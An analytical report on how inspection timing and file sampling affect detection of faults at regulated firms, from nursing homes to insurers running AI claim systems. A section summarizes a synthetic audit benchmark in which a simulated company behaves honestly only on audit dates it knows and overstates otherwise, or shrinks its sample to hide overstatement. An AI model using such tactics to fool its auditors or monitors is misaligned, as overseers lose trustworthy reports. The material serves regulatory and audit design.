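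Effort jumps during the inspection. It then falls over about 20 weeks, while inspectors may return to check on repairs, but stays above normal. After that it is flat until the hazard of another inspection starts to climb, and then rises with it. The share of patients who survive the next four weeks follows the same U-shape.

Outside the inspection week, average effort varies only slightly, by less than a fifth of the standard deviation of a home's effort in the middle of the cycle. A one-standard-deviation rise in effort is associated with 5.4 percent lower mortality, so a rise of 0.15 standard deviations would mean about 0.8 percent fewer deaths. That difference would be hard to notice in a single home, but it adds up across the whole country.

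Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether homes admitted healthier patients when an inspection was near. They predicted each patient's survival from information that predated the stay, such as age and diagnosis. Predicted survival barely changed over the cycle, and they could rule out changes larger than 0.02 percent among all patients in a home. The pattern was similar when they followed patients for up to a year, so the extra effort did more than postpone deaths by a few weeks. Perhaps the best evidence that inspections cause the cycle is that effort climbs sooner in states that inspect more often. For-profit homes also respond more than non-profit ones.

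It is less clear that homes respond only to a general sense of risk, because some might learn the exact date. Gandhi and colleagues obtained the starting dates of inspections through a freedom of information request and found that staffing rose on the first day but not before it, which suggests that homes had no tip-off. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, are more cautious. The federal agency's contact for the data told them that reported starting dates are unreliable. They also point out that managers often set rosters in advance, so extra nurses on the first day could be a sign that someone knew. However, a tip-off a few days ahead couldn't explain why effort starts to rise months before the inspection.

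The number of violations inspectors find seems to change little over the inspection cycle. An inspection that comes ten weeks sooner after the last one finds only about 0.1 more. Lapses happen mostly in weeks when inspectors don't come, so an agency that judged its timing by these counts would conclude that predictability hardly matters.

### Why even risk can produce more effort

Gandhi and colleagues found that effort rises quickly as the risk of an inspection increases from zero to a low level, and more slowly after that. This concave relationship determines whether a regulator gains by spreading the risk evenly.

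Suppose examiners visit the hypothetical insurer about once a year, and its reviewers open the claimant's evidence more often when a visit is more likely. The examiners could set the chance of a visit at zero for half the year and 4 percent a week for the other half, or at 2 percent every week. Both schedules give the same number of visits on average. The table shows the share of claims in which reviewers open the evidence, for three invented responses to the chance of a visit.

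| | Concave response | Linear response | Convex response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of a visit | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% risk each week | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| 4% risk each week | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Yearly average, concentrated risk | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Yearly average, even risk | 80% | 70% | 55% |

If the response is concave, spreading the risk of a visit evenly over the year leads reviewers to open the evidence in 5,000 more of the year's 50,000 claims, with the same number of visits. If it is linear, the timing doesn't change how often they open the evidence on average. If it is convex, because reviewers ignore a small risk and respond only to a large one, spreading the risk evenly leads them to open the evidence in fewer claims.

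A nursing home's response is probably concave because extra effort gets more expensive as the home does more. A manager can fill the first few hours from existing staff, but soon needs overtime or temporary nurses. Each extra hour also prevents fewer violations, since a home that already does most things right has few left to prevent.

### What random timing would save

No state has tried inspecting nursing homes at a constant risk, so Gandhi and colleagues built a model to estimate what would happen. Each week, the model home chooses how much effort to make. If an inspection comes, the number of violations depends mostly on recent effort, with the current week counting for 75 percent and the week before for about 19 percent. The home weighs those violations against the weekly cost of effort:

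cost = 2.12e² + 22.56(e − s)² − 0.016e

Here e is this week's effort and s is the running average of earlier effort. The first term makes high effort increasingly expensive. The second makes sudden changes expensive, because a home has to recruit and train people to raise its effort, and lay them off or cut their shifts to lower it. The last term is negligible. Gandhi and colleagues chose the numbers to make the model reproduce the cycle in the real data, then changed the inspection hazard and calculated the new level of effort. They converted effort into lives using the observed relationship between effort and survival.

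| Inspection policy | Lives saved a year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed week, current number of inspections | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current timing and number | 886 | 56.3% |
| Constant risk, current number | 978 | 54.8% |
| Current timing, 25% more inspections | 1,112 | 58.9% |

A constant risk of inspection would save 92 more lives a year than the current timing. To save as many lives without changing the timing, inspectors would need to make roughly 1,500 more visits a year, an increase of about 10 percent. The average inspection lasts nearly five days, so avoiding those extra visits would save substantial time for agencies that already struggle to keep up.

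Under random timing, some homes would go a long time without an inspection, and the regulator's knowledge of them would become outdated. The last column shows the share of its uncertainty about a home's quality that the regulator has resolved in an average week. Random timing lowers this share from 56.3 to 54.8 percent, a relative drop of 2.7 percent. But both figures include 46.7 points for knowledge of the home's permanent quality, which the model assumes the regulator has whatever the timing. Up-to-date knowledge alone falls from 9.6 to 8.1 points, or by about 16 percent. Saving 92 lives may still justify that loss.

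Gandhi and colleagues also report that extra inspections save 50 percent more lives when the timing is random, but the totals in their results imply a much smaller difference. Adding 25 percent more inspections saves another 226 lives under current timing and another 247 under a constant risk of inspection, or about 9 percent more.

The narrow confidence interval for the 92 lives, 88 to 96, covers only uncertainty about the model's numbers, not the possibility that homes would react to a new policy in some way the model leaves out. Constant risk would also conflict with current law. If every home had a 1 in 53 chance of an inspection each week, about 29 percent of gaps between inspections would exceed the 15-month limit, and 14 percent would exceed two years. A state could keep the limit and randomize within it, but a home that had gone 14 months without an inspection would then know that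 one was coming.

### What happens during the visit

Chen and Dillender compared each home's staffing in the days around an inspection with its staffing on the same weekday in the same month. On the peak day, nurses at the average home worked 10.2 extra hours in total and nursing assistants 6.6. Homes also admitted up to 9 percent fewer new patients and temporarily discharged up to 4 percent more, mostly to hospitals, which left more staff for each remaining patient. Temporary discharges peaked earlier than staffing did. Nearly all of these changes stopped as soon as the inspection ended.

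Inspectors therefore see better care than patients usually get. But Chen and Dillender found that the resulting ratings still help distinguish good homes from bad ones. Because sicker patients may choose different homes, they relied on people's tendency to go to a home nearby, which means that where someone lives affects whether they end up in a highly rated home. In 5.6 million cases, a stay in a home with an above-median rating lowered the risk of death within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or 5.2 percent. The ratings predicted quality better among homes that added fewer staff during inspections. Even so, the ratings explained only about a tenth of the variation in how homes affect mortality.

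This distinction between relative and absolute quality matters for insurance, where the benchmark error rate is an absolute standard. Suppose three insurers mishandle 6, 9 and 12 percent of claims on ordinary days, but only 4, 6 and 8 percent while examiners are watching. The examiners would still rank the three correctly, but they would find only one insurer above the 7 percent benchmark, when two exceed it on ordinary days. Files that the insurers closed before they knew of the examination would give the true rates.

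An inspection can also change conduct afterwards by forcing a company to fix what inspectors found. Chen and Dillender followed 14 kinds of violation and found that some citations led to lasting improvements within a few months, while others, which tended to have vaguer criteria and lower fines, had little effect. A company with little to lose from a citation also has little reason to behave better before an inspection, even if it can't predict the date.

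Restaurants respond to much shorter warnings than nursing homes do. In Las Vegas, they did worse when they were the first in their building to be inspected than when an inspection of another restaurant there gave them an hour or so to prepare. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, earlier found a similar but smaller effect in Los Angeles County. Inspectors there found 7.75 percent more violations at a restaurant, and 16.3 percent more of the most serious kind, on days when it was the only one they inspected in its building than on days when they inspected several. These figures probably understate the effect because the records gave only the date of each inspection, so the comparison group included restaurants that were inspected first and also had no warning.

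Makofske argues that restaurants would have to improve if every inspection were a surprise, since they would otherwise get worse grades than they do now. This is plausible but untested, because neither study observed restaurants on days without an inspector. Makofske also warns, based on the Las Vegas study, that regulators who send more inspectors to places with bad results may end up targeting the businesses that are worst at seeing inspectors coming, while the worst offenders escape. An insurer whose software supplier tips it off about examinations elsewhere could escape in the same way.

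### When regular dates are better

A regulator inspects companies both to make them behave well and to learn how they are doing. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, show mathematically that random timing suits the first purpose and regular timing the second.

In their model, a company's quality is either high or low and changes at random, but effort makes high quality more likely. Customers can't see quality, so the company's income depends on its reputation, which changes sharply when the regulator publishes an inspection result. Effort today pays off only if the quality it creates lasts until the next inspection. The company will therefore keep making an effort only if, at every moment,

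average of e^(−(r + λ)T) ≥ q

where T is the time until the next inspection, r is the rate at which the company discounts future income, and λ is the speed at which quality changes. The threshold q is higher when effort costs more.

Suppose r + λ is 1 per year and q is 0.5. A regulator who inspects on fixed dates must visit every 8.3 months, while one who keeps the risk of inspection constant needs to visit only every 12 months on average. The fixed schedule takes 44 percent more visits because the company must have enough reason to behave even on the day after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. Its incentive then grows beyond what is needed as the next date approaches, whereas a constant risk keeps the incentive just sufficient every day.

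If the regulator mainly wants information, a visit soon after the last one is of little use, since little will have changed. Regular reviews avoid this. Varas and colleagues found that a regulator who cares about both purposes should give each company a "holiday" after an inspection. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some companies at once and puts the rest in a pool from which it picks at random. With the numbers above and a three-month holiday, it would inspect 28 percent of companies when their holiday ended and the rest at an average rate of once a year. The average gap would be 11.6 months, so the holiday would require only about 4 percent more inspections than constant risk. Insurers would probably welcome such a rule, because a company that had just been through a long examination would know it wouldn't face another until its holiday ended.

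The case for random dates is weaker when evidence of past conduct lasts. In the model of Varas and colleagues, an inspection reveals only the company's current quality, so a company can make up for neglect in January by working hard in December. But if examiners read an insurer's files from January, the insurer knows at the time that they will see what it did, whether they come on a fixed date or a random one. In the simplest case, where the insurer cares equally about punishment now and later, the timing makes no difference to its conduct.

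Random dates regain their advantage if something other than an examination might expose the misconduct. Suppose that each year there is a 50 percent chance that a lawsuit or news report will end an insurer's misconduct. If examiners are certain to come after two years, they have only a 25 percent chance of catching it first. If they toss a coin between coming after one year and after three, the chance is 31 percent (the average of 50 and 12.5), although the average wait is the same. The examination is therefore a bigger threat when its date is random. But with a coin toss, an insurer that gets through the first year knows it won't be examined until the end of the third, a problem examiners can avoid by keeping the risk of an examination constant over time.

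By contrast, investors checking on a startup's progress can sometimes motivate its founders at the lowest cost by fixing the dates in advance. The project ends when it succeeds, so slacking prolongs it, and even a distant check remains a threat.

Regular dates may also be better when companies report their own faults. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, model a regulator who wants a company both to comply and to admit when it doesn't. The best policy in their model is to inspect at regular intervals and suspend inspections while the company reports that it isn't complying. Insurance regulators have discussed letting companies report their own faults without risking fines. If they allowed this, the case for random examinations would be less clear.

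For insurers, the timing of a visit should therefore have little effect on conduct that letters and logs record. Random timing has the most potential to change conduct that leaves no record, such as how carefully reviewers read the evidence.

### Secret dates in a simulated audit

A random schedule doesn't help if the company can find out the dates. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, tested this in a simulation of repeated audits, designed with AI regulation in mind. The simulation is entirely synthetic, and they chose most of the numbers to make particular tricks possible.

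A simulated company reports one figure about its system every six months for six years. The true figure starts at 50 percent and drifts at random. An auditor checks four of the 12 reports against the truth and objects if the gap is too large to be sampling error. The company wants to overstate the figure by five percentage points without getting caught.

When the company knew which four of its twelve reports the auditor would check, it told the truth in those and overstated the other eight. The auditor never caught it, even though a computer had drawn the four dates at random. When the dates were secret, the auditor caught the company in all 30 runs. A company that overstated every report was caught at the second or third one on average. One that guessed four dates and told the truth only on those was caught slightly later. It could escape only by guessing all four dates correctly, a 1 in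 495 chance.

Burnat and Davidson also tried starting with a few audits and adding more after a suspicious result. A company that knew the starting dates was honest on those dates, so it never triggered the extra audits. An insurance department that waits for warning signs before it looks more closely has the same weakness if companies know where it looks first.

Keeping audit dates secret wouldn't stop a company from overstating its results if it controls the evidence. In another test, the company based its report on 100 cases when it could have used 1,000. This raised the margin of error from about 3 to 10 percentage points, so a five-point overstatement passed every audit. The auditor caught the overstatement only when it required at least 500 cases.

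The simulation can't show whether secrecy improves conduct, because the simulated company gains nothing by cheating, faces no penalty and doesn't change its behavior when the auditor catches it. The result is about detection and follows almost directly from the set-up. It is still a useful reminder that a department should keep its list of examination dates confidential, including from suppliers.

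### Whether software would show stronger cycles

Nursing homes change their staffing slowly because sudden changes are expensive. In the model of Gandhi and colleagues, the coefficient on changing effort is more than ten times the one on high effort itself. The hypothetical insurer, however, can change its denial threshold at almost no cost, so its conduct could shift much more abruptly around each examination. It wouldn't need to become careful months ahead, and could return to its old settings the day after the examiners left.

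This applies only to faults that managers know about and profit from. Managers who fix an honest mistake have no reason to bring it back, but a nursing home saves on wages every week that it makes less effort.

Even a sharp cycle doesn't guarantee that random timing would help, because a setting is either on or off. Suppose the managers know about the system's 600 wrong denials, which save the company $3 million a year, or about $58,000 a week. Suppose also that examiners impose a fine only if the fault is active when they arrive. The managers will turn the fault off in any week when the expected fine exceeds $58,000.

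| Fine | Risk of 0% for half the year and 4% a week for the rest | Risk of 2% every week |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Fault always on | Fault always on |
| $2 million | Fault off for half the year | Fault always on |
| $4 million | Fault off for half the year | Fault always off |

With a $4 million fine, evenly spread risk protects claimants all year, while concentrated risk protects them for half of it. With a $2 million fine, evenly spread risk is worse because it is never high enough to make the managers act. A regulator should therefore check that the penalty is large enough before randomizing its visits. Florida's recent fines on 12 pharmacy benefit managers averaged only about $1 million each, although those companies are very different businesses from this insurer.

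Most insurance departments also visit each insurer far less often than once a year. If a department examined 50 of its 1,000 insurers each year at random, the weekly risk would be about 0.1 percent, a twentieth of the average for nursing homes. The fine would then have to exceed $60 million to outweigh the savings from the 600 denials. The nursing home results provide little evidence of how companies respond to risks that small.

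The department would do better to hold the insurer responsible for the whole period since the last examination. If examiners read the log of settings and order the insurer to pay every wrongly denied claim plus a penalty, the insurer gains very little by turning the fault off before the visit. This works even if the date is predictable, provided the log is complete and unaltered.

The people who check the system's decisions are more like nurses, because they cost money every week and the insurer can save by having fewer of them or giving them less time. Their effort would probably rise and fall with the risk of an examination, perhaps faster than in nursing homes, since an insurer can move employees from other work. Random timing is more promising for human review than for the software's settings, because the number of reviewers can rise gradually and the response to examination risk may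 be concave.

A regulator of AI systems might also lose less information by timing its visits at random. If a supplier replaces its model every month, an examination reveals little about the version in use a few months later. The regulator's knowledge will be out of date for most of the time between visits, whether the gap is three years or five.

Departments could look for such cycles themselves by using dated decision logs to plot three measures against the weeks since the last examination: the denial rate, the time reviewers spend on each claim and the share of decisions they change. The nursing home cycle is so faint that researchers needed data from thousands of homes to see it. If a company changed its denial threshold before every visit and changed it back afterwards, the cycle would be much easier to spot, and two visits might be enough to reveal it.

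## Drawing and reading a sample of decisions

How examiners draw their sample of files determines what they can conclude, whether or not the company knew they were coming. NAIC describes its sampling method in chapter 14 of the 2017 handbook. The method has probably changed little since then, because the sampling chapter in the 2025 edition, now chapter 17, has the same section headings, according to the contents list in NAIC's *Overview of Market Regulation Oversight*. The regulators' current review could change the method, but they don't expect to implement reforms until late 2027 or 2028, according to NAIC's *Market Regulation and Consumer Affairs (D) Committee* (2026). In Washington State, an examination follows the version of the handbook in force when it begins, according to the Washington Administrative Code's *Procedures manuals*.

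### Defining the population

The examiner first defines the population by period, function and place, for example every homeowners claim the company decided in one state in 2025. If she defines it too broadly and samples 500 fire claims from the whole country, perhaps seven will come from any one state, too few to reveal much about that state.

The NAIC rules out applying a result from a Chicago office to one in Philadelphia. This makes sense when the offices have different staff. But if both run the same version of an AI system with the same settings, a fault in Chicago is a strong reason to expect one in Philadelphia. The examiner would first have to confirm that the versions and settings match.

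The examiner also has to decide whether to count claims or decisions. A claimant who sends in a missing document may trigger a second decision on the same claim, and an appeal may trigger a third. If the list has one row per decision, that claim is three times as likely to enter the sample as a claim with a single decision. If she wants an error rate for claims, she should remove the repeats before she draws the sample.

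Next, the examiner checks the list against the company's financial statements. Even for paid claims, the totals rarely match to the dollar, and the NAIC accepts that reconciling them is expensive and sometimes unnecessary. The ACLI includes this reconciliation among the practices it says burden insurers without good reason.

Financial totals don't help the examiner check a list of denied claims, because the insurer paid nothing on those claims. The examiner can compare the number of denials with the company's Market Conduct Annual Statement, but the definitions may differ. In NAIC's *Market Conduct Regulation Modernization* (2026), a collection of industry comments, NAMIC points out that states disagree about which claims count as "denied", "withdrawn" or "closed without payment". An insurer could therefore leave many refusals off its list without lying. If an AI system's supplier charges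 for each decision, its invoices may be a better check. Gaps in the claim numbers are also a warning sign that the list is incomplete.

When part of the data is missing or corrupt, the examiner can sample from the records that survive, as long as she limits her conclusion to those records. If the supplier deleted the logs for the version it ran in March, a sample from the other months can't show how that version behaved.

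### Keeping the company from choosing the files

Once the examiner has defined the population, every file in it must have the same chance of selection. The NAIC uses the term "pre-selection" for any departure from this, intentional or not. An examiner who skips the bottom shelf because it is hard to reach may miss all of one adjuster's files.

NAIC also cites a 1936 poll by the magazine *Literary Digest*, which wrongly predicted that Alfred Landon would defeat Franklin Roosevelt. The magazine had polled people on lists of telephone and car owners, who were richer than most voters. The same method had worked in earlier elections, when income had less to do with how people voted. A biased list of AI decisions could fail in the same way. Suppose the company's list always leaves out claims with photographed repair estimates. A sample from that list will be accurate as long as the system handles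 photographs as well as it handles other documents, but will become misleading if an update changes that.

The NAIC says that if regulators relied entirely on the company, "there would be no need for regulators to be there at ...". The examiner should therefore take the complete list and draw the sample herself with a random number generator.

### The first sample

The examiner starts with an acceptance sample, which she uses only to decide whether she needs a larger one. For a population of 50,000 claims, the NAIC sets this first sample at 109 files. If she finds three errors or fewer, she clears the process; otherwise, she draws the larger sample.

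The cutoff comes from asking how often a company with a true error rate of 7 percent would do this well by luck:

| Errors in 109 files | Chance of this many or fewer if the true rate is 7% | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | less than 0.1% | Clear |
| 1 | 0.3% | Clear |
| 2 | 1.6% | Clear |
| 3 | 4.8% | Clear |
| 4 | 11.4% | Second sample |
| 5 | 21.7% | Second sample |

NAIC wants at least 95 percent confidence, so it clears a company only when a company with the maximum tolerated error rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of doing as well. For matters other than claims, the maximum tolerated error rate is 10 percent. The examiner reads 116 files and clears the company if they contain six errors or fewer.

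The number of files examiners need hardly depends on the size of the population. They need 105 files for a population of 1,000 claims, and a sample large enough for 50,000 claims is also large enough for 50 million.

The chance that a company passes depends on its true error rate, p:

chance of clearing = sum, for k = 0 to 3, of C(109, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(109 − k)

Here k is the number of errors in the sample, and C(109, k) is the number of ways to choose k files out of 109. The formula treats the draws as independent, while NAIC's table accounts for examiners not drawing the same file twice, but with 50,000 claims the difference is negligible. At a true error rate of 3 percent, the chances of zero, one, two and three errors are about 3.6, 12.2, 20.4 and 22.5 percent, so the chance of three or fewer is about 59 percent.

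| True error rate | Chance of clearing the first sample |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 2% | 82% |
| 3% | 59% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 7% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.4% |

A company with an error rate of 3 percent, less than half the benchmark, will face a second sample about four times in ten. The NAIC accepts these false alarms because regulators worry more about missing a bad company than about reading too many files.

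Some auditors read fewer files and clear a company only if they find no errors. For 50,000 claims, 42 files would be enough to rule out a 7 percent error rate with the same confidence. But a company with a true rate of 3 percent would fail about 72 percent of the time, and the second samples would add back most of the files the auditors had avoided reading. NAIC recommends this method only when examiners already expect very few errors.

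### Benchmark and tolerance

The procedure uses the number 7 in two ways. It is the benchmark error rate, which is the legal threshold for presuming a general business practice, and also the tolerance level, which is an input to the calculation that determines whether the examiner reads more files. NAIC strongly cautions against confusing the two.

A company with seven errors in 109 files has an error rate of 6.4 percent, which is below the 7 percent benchmark, but it doesn't pass, because a company with a true rate of 7 percent would get seven errors or fewer about half the time. A manager who has heard that regulators "tolerate 7 percent" might reasonably feel cheated. NAMIC told NAIC that examiners in different states apply different error thresholds to samples and reach different conclusions on identical facts. Some of that disagreement could come from confusing the two meanings of the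 7 percent benchmark, although NAMIC doesn't say so.

### Why a second sample is necessary

A company that fails the first sample may still be within the benchmark. Four errors in 109 files is a rate of only 3.7 percent. The examiner can't rule out a true rate of 7 percent, but she has no evidence for it either. NAIC therefore warns that the first sample cannot establish that a company's error rate is above the benchmark.

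NAIC's warning is too strong if taken literally. If the true error rate were 7 percent, only about 4 percent of samples would contain 13 or more errors, so an examiner who finds 30 already has strong evidence against the company. She would still need a second sample to estimate the rate precisely, and the company's lawyers could quote the warning if she skipped it. Under laws with no frequency threshold, one faulty file can be enough to establish a violation.

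The size of the second sample depends on how precise the examiner wants to be:

S = N × z² × P(1 − P) ÷ [(N − 1) × e² + z² × P(1 − P)]

S is the number of files, N is the population, e is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. P is the examiner's guess at the error rate, which she can take from the first sample. If she has no idea, she can use 50 percent, which gives the largest sample. For 50,000 claims:

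| Margin of error | Guess of 3.7% | Guess of 7% | Guess of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 152 files | 277 files | 1,045 files |
| 2 percentage points | 340 files | 618 files | 2,291 files |
| 1 percentage point | 1,333 files | 2,382 files | 8,057 files |

Suppose an examiner reads 340 files and finds 12 errors, or 3.5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 5.5 percent, so the company is below the 7 percent benchmark. If she finds 34 errors, the estimate is 10 percent, but the interval runs from 6.8 to 13.2 percent, and the company can argue that its true rate might be just under 7. The NAIC has examiners publish the interval, so the company will know it can make this argument. Reading more files would probably settle whether the true rate is above the benchmark.

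AHIP, a trade association of health insurers, complained to NAIC that one contract examiner had requested 800 claims, and that other examiners demand every record when a sample would do. But 800 files isn't excessive for a second sample, since at an error rate of 7 percent it gives a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. The ACLI noted that assembling a sample can take a company as much work as producing documents for a larger number of policies. In that case, most of the extra work in a larger sample falls to whoever reads the files.

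The examiner must also decide which errors to count together. In an example from the NAIC, she reads 400 homeowners policies to check their prices. She finds 21 overcharges, 14 undercharges, ten errors unrelated to price and ten files with too little information to judge. Counting all of these as errors gives a rate of 13.75 percent, with an interval wholly above the 10 percent benchmark, but no single kind exceeds 5.25 percent. An examiner should decide how to group errors before she reads the files, or the company will suspect she chose the grouping to get the result.

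### One fault among 50,000 claims

A sample of 109 files from all of the hypothetical insurer's claims would contain an average of 1.3 of its 600 wrong denials, and the insurer would pass about 96 times in 100. A larger sample wouldn't change the verdict, because the overall error rate is 1.2 percent. It would only make the examiner more certain that the rate is below 7 percent.

The result changes completely if she defines the population differently:

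| Population | Claims | Error rate | Errors expected in 109 files | Chance of clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 50,000 | 1.2% | 1.3 | 96% |
| Denied claims | 5,600 | 10.7% | 11.7 | 0.2% |
| The unusual class | 1,000 | 60% | 65 | practically zero |

Sampling only denied claims is an ordinary choice, since NAIC's standard data requests already separate paid claims from unpaid ones. The examiner can do this without knowing about the fault. It excludes 44,400 paid claims, none of which can be a wrong denial, and so raises the error rate above the benchmark.

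Sampling only adverse decisions works less well in other settings. If an employer's hiring software rejects 19 of every 20 applicants, a sample of rejections will have only a slightly higher error rate than a sample of all decisions. A sample of denied claims also leaves out claims that were approved but paid too little.

If the examiner already suspects the unusual class and draws all 109 files from it, about 65 will be wrong. The confidence interval would run from about 51 to 69 percent, or about 510 to 690 wrongly denied people, but the sample would identify only about 65 of them. To find and pay the others, the insurer would have to review every denial in the class or replay the decisions through a corrected system.

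NAIC's rule against pre-selection applies only to how examiners choose files within a class, so it would not support an insurer's objection that the examiner picked the class to make the insurer look bad. If a few bad files led her to the class, though, she should leave them out and test the class with new files, so that the files that raised the suspicion don't also count as proof of it.

### Stratified sampling

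An examiner who doesn't know where the fault is can divide the population into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. This guarantees that small groups appear in the sample.

CAR, a Massachusetts organization that takes on car insurance policies from other insurers, audits how those insurers handle claims. According to its *Commercial Claims Performance Standards* (2026), auditors review 220 commercial vehicle claims per company every two years, 55 from each of four types of coverage. They select the claims at random from CAR's own database, so the company cannot choose them. They also test whether the company handles claims on policies it has passed to CAR differently from claims on policies it has kept. An examiner could similarly compare claims that the software decided alone with claims that went to a person.

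To calculate an overall error rate, the examiner has to weight each stratum by its share of the population. Suppose she reads 55 files from the hypothetical insurer's unusual class and 55 from all other claims, and finds 33 errors in the first group and none in the second. The raw error rate is 30 percent (33 out of 110). But the unusual class is 2 percent of claims and has an error rate of 60 percent (33 out of 55), so the weighted rate is 1.2 percent (2 percent of 60 percent).

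Now suppose that the insurer sorts its claims into 20 classes and the examiner has no idea which one is faulty. She can read 100 files drawn at random from all claims, or five from each class:

| Wrong denials in the sample | 100 files at random | Five files from each of 20 classes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 70% | 99% |
| At least two | 34% | 91% |
| At least three | 12% | 68% |

With the same amount of reading, the stratified sample is far more likely to contain several wrong denials, all in the same group of five. If she draws only from denied claims, she can expect about four of the five denials from the faulty class to be wrong.

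Five files are too few to prove anything about a class. If every class had a true error rate of 1 percent, about one of the 20 would still have an error in its five files by chance. The errors indicate where to draw a proper sample next.

Stratifying by class helps only if the fault is more common in some classes than in others. If the system wrongly denies claims with photographed estimates, and these are spread evenly over all 20 classes, the stratified sample does no better than the random one. The examiner can also stratify by model version, claim language or document format. Sampling claims with scores close to the denial threshold is another option, but it would miss a fault that produces wrong decisions with scores far from the threshold.

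When she has no good theory, she should probably start with a random sample of denials. It would contain about 12 wrong denials wherever the fault lay, and someone reading those might notice that every estimate was a photograph, even if the company's data had no column for this.

### What a reader can judge from a file

The examiner's most important task is to check whether the evidence supports the decision, which she can often do without knowing anything about the model. She reads the policy, the claim and the repair estimate, and decides whether the insurer should have paid. Ideally she decides before she sees the outcome, since a confident denial letter could influence her.

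The examiner will sometimes be wrong. If she marked 2 percent of sound decisions as errors, the apparent error rate across the hypothetical insurer's claims would rise from 1.2 to about 3.2 percent, and the chance of clearing the first sample would fall from 96 to 54 percent. Careless reading could therefore affect the result more than chance in which files are selected. A department can measure the problem by having two examiners read some of the same files separately. The company's right to answer each criticism also helps, but only with mistakes that count against it, because the company won't complain if she passes a bad file.

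Some files won't contain enough evidence to judge the decision. The examiner shouldn't replace them with easier ones, because files with missing evidence may be the ones the system handles badly. In its homeowners example, NAIC counts such files as errors. It may be fairer to report them separately, since an incomplete record is a failing but doesn't show that the claimant deserved to be paid.

It is harder to tell whether the reason in the denial letter is the real one. The model may produce only a score, and a separate program may then attach the reason that seems to fit best. The file can disprove a stated reason, for example if the reason is a missing estimate but the file contains one dated before the letter. But a reason that is consistent with the file may still have had no effect on the score. To find out, examiners would have to change the part of the claim that the reason refers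 to and run the claim through the system again.

The examiner learns more about human review from the files she has already marked as wrong than from a record that an employee clicked "approve". If an employee approved all 65 wrong denials in the sample from the unusual class, human review isn't catching this fault, however long the employee spent on each one. To assess review fairly, the examiner also needs the cases in which staff corrected the system. Those claims have the right outcome, so she would otherwise overlook them.

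Complaint files are worth reading the same way, but they are not a random sample. In an NAIC example, an examiner finds ten violations in 20 files that she didn't choose at random. She can cite the company for ten violations but can't conclude that half of all its files are faulty. If all six people who complained about the hypothetical insurer were right, the examiner has found six wrong denials and has a good idea of where to sample.

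### Whether an average is the right test

At a May 2026 meeting, Missouri's insurance director, Angela Nelson, questioned whether sampling is necessary for automated health claims, according to NAIC's *Market Conduct Regulation Modernization (D) Working Group* (2026). She also mentioned a diagnostic code that a program cross-references incorrectly. Once someone knows about such a fault, the insurer can search for every claim with that code instead of sampling, but sampling is still useful for finding faults that nobody knows about yet.

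The benchmark suits software less well than the sampling does. At 7 percent, an insurer with 50,000 claims could get 3,500 wrong each year without triggering the presumption. That may be tolerable if the mistakes have hundreds of causes, because removing them all would be very expensive, but it is harder to defend if they share one cause that a programmer could fix in an afternoon. An insurer could also lower its error rate without correcting any mistakes. If the hypothetical insurer took on another 50,000 simple claims and decided them all correctly, its rate would fall from 1.2 to 0.6 percent, but the same 600 people would still go unpaid.

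There is still a good case for keeping the average, because it lets regulators compare software with the people it replaced. If the insurer's adjusters used to get 5 percent of claims wrong, the system has cut wrong decisions from 2,500 to 600. A rule against every repeated fault might push the insurer back to a method that harms more people, although claimants in the unusual class would be much better off with the adjusters.

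Using the average also protects companies from an examiner who keeps dividing the data until something looks bad. Suppose a system makes mistakes at random in 1 percent of claims, and the examiner sorts 50,000 claims into 5,000 groups of ten. About 21 groups would have an error rate of 20 percent or more by chance. The average also includes the combined effect of many small faults, which a search for one large cause would miss.

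Regulators could keep the benchmark and change what examiners do with the errors they find. In about 69 of every 100 first samples, the examiner would find one, two or three of the hypothetical insurer's wrong denials and then clear the company, because up to three errors are acceptable. This is sensible when human adjusters make the decisions, but when software makes them, the examiner should first ask the company what caused each error and how many other decisions the same cause affected.

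The company may reply that the error was an isolated mistake. The examiner can check this quickly by reading ten more claims of the same kind. If the system wrongly denies 60 percent of such claims, the chance that it decided all ten correctly is about 1 in 10,000.

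## Testing the running system against its records

An examiner who finds a wrong denial in a file will want to know what caused it and how many other claimants the same cause affected. The documents may not show this, but she can run the claim through the system again, alter parts of it and see whether the decision changes. Each step of the test compares two things that should agree, such as the log and the customer's letter. A mismatch often has an innocent explanation, which she should rule out before she writes a criticism.

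### Preserving the system

The examiner needs the system as it was when it made the decisions, so she starts by securing the model version, settings and logs, with a preservation order if necessary. She should test a copy disconnected from the live system. Otherwise, resubmitting a claim might trigger a second payment, and a model that learns from new cases might change during the test.

She then checks that she has the right copy. If the company recorded a hash when it installed the model, the preserved file should have the same hash. A different hash could mean that someone preserved another version or edited the file. But converting a model to a newer file format also changes the hash, without necessarily changing any decisions.

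A server failure can also leave a gap in the logs. The examiner can compare the gap with the insurer's decision letters. If the log is blank for one afternoon and the insurer issued no decisions that afternoon, a failure is plausible. If the insurer issued 30 denials, the system was working and the log is incomplete.

### Replaying recorded claims

In a replay, the examiner runs the recorded inputs through the preserved version and checks whether it gives the recorded decision. Because this is automated, she can often replay all 50,000 of the hypothetical insurer's claims. If she can replay only some, she should choose them at random. If she replays 300 and all of them match, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of all the claims would fail to match.

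The examiner should compare scores as well as decisions. If the system denies claims that score above 0.5, a score that moves from 0.1 to 0.4 leaves the decision unchanged but still shows that something is different.

| Where the mismatches occur | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores very close to the threshold | Different hardware rounds numbers differently | See whether the scores differ only in the last decimal places |
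| Every claim after a certain date | The copy is an older or newer version | Read the supplier's update log |
| Claims that use outside data, such as credit reports | The outside data have changed | Use the data the system received at the time |
| Claims that depend on elapsed time | The software counts days up to today | Set the test computer's clock to the original date |
| Claims that an employee handled | The employee overruled the system | Find the entry with the employee's name and the time |

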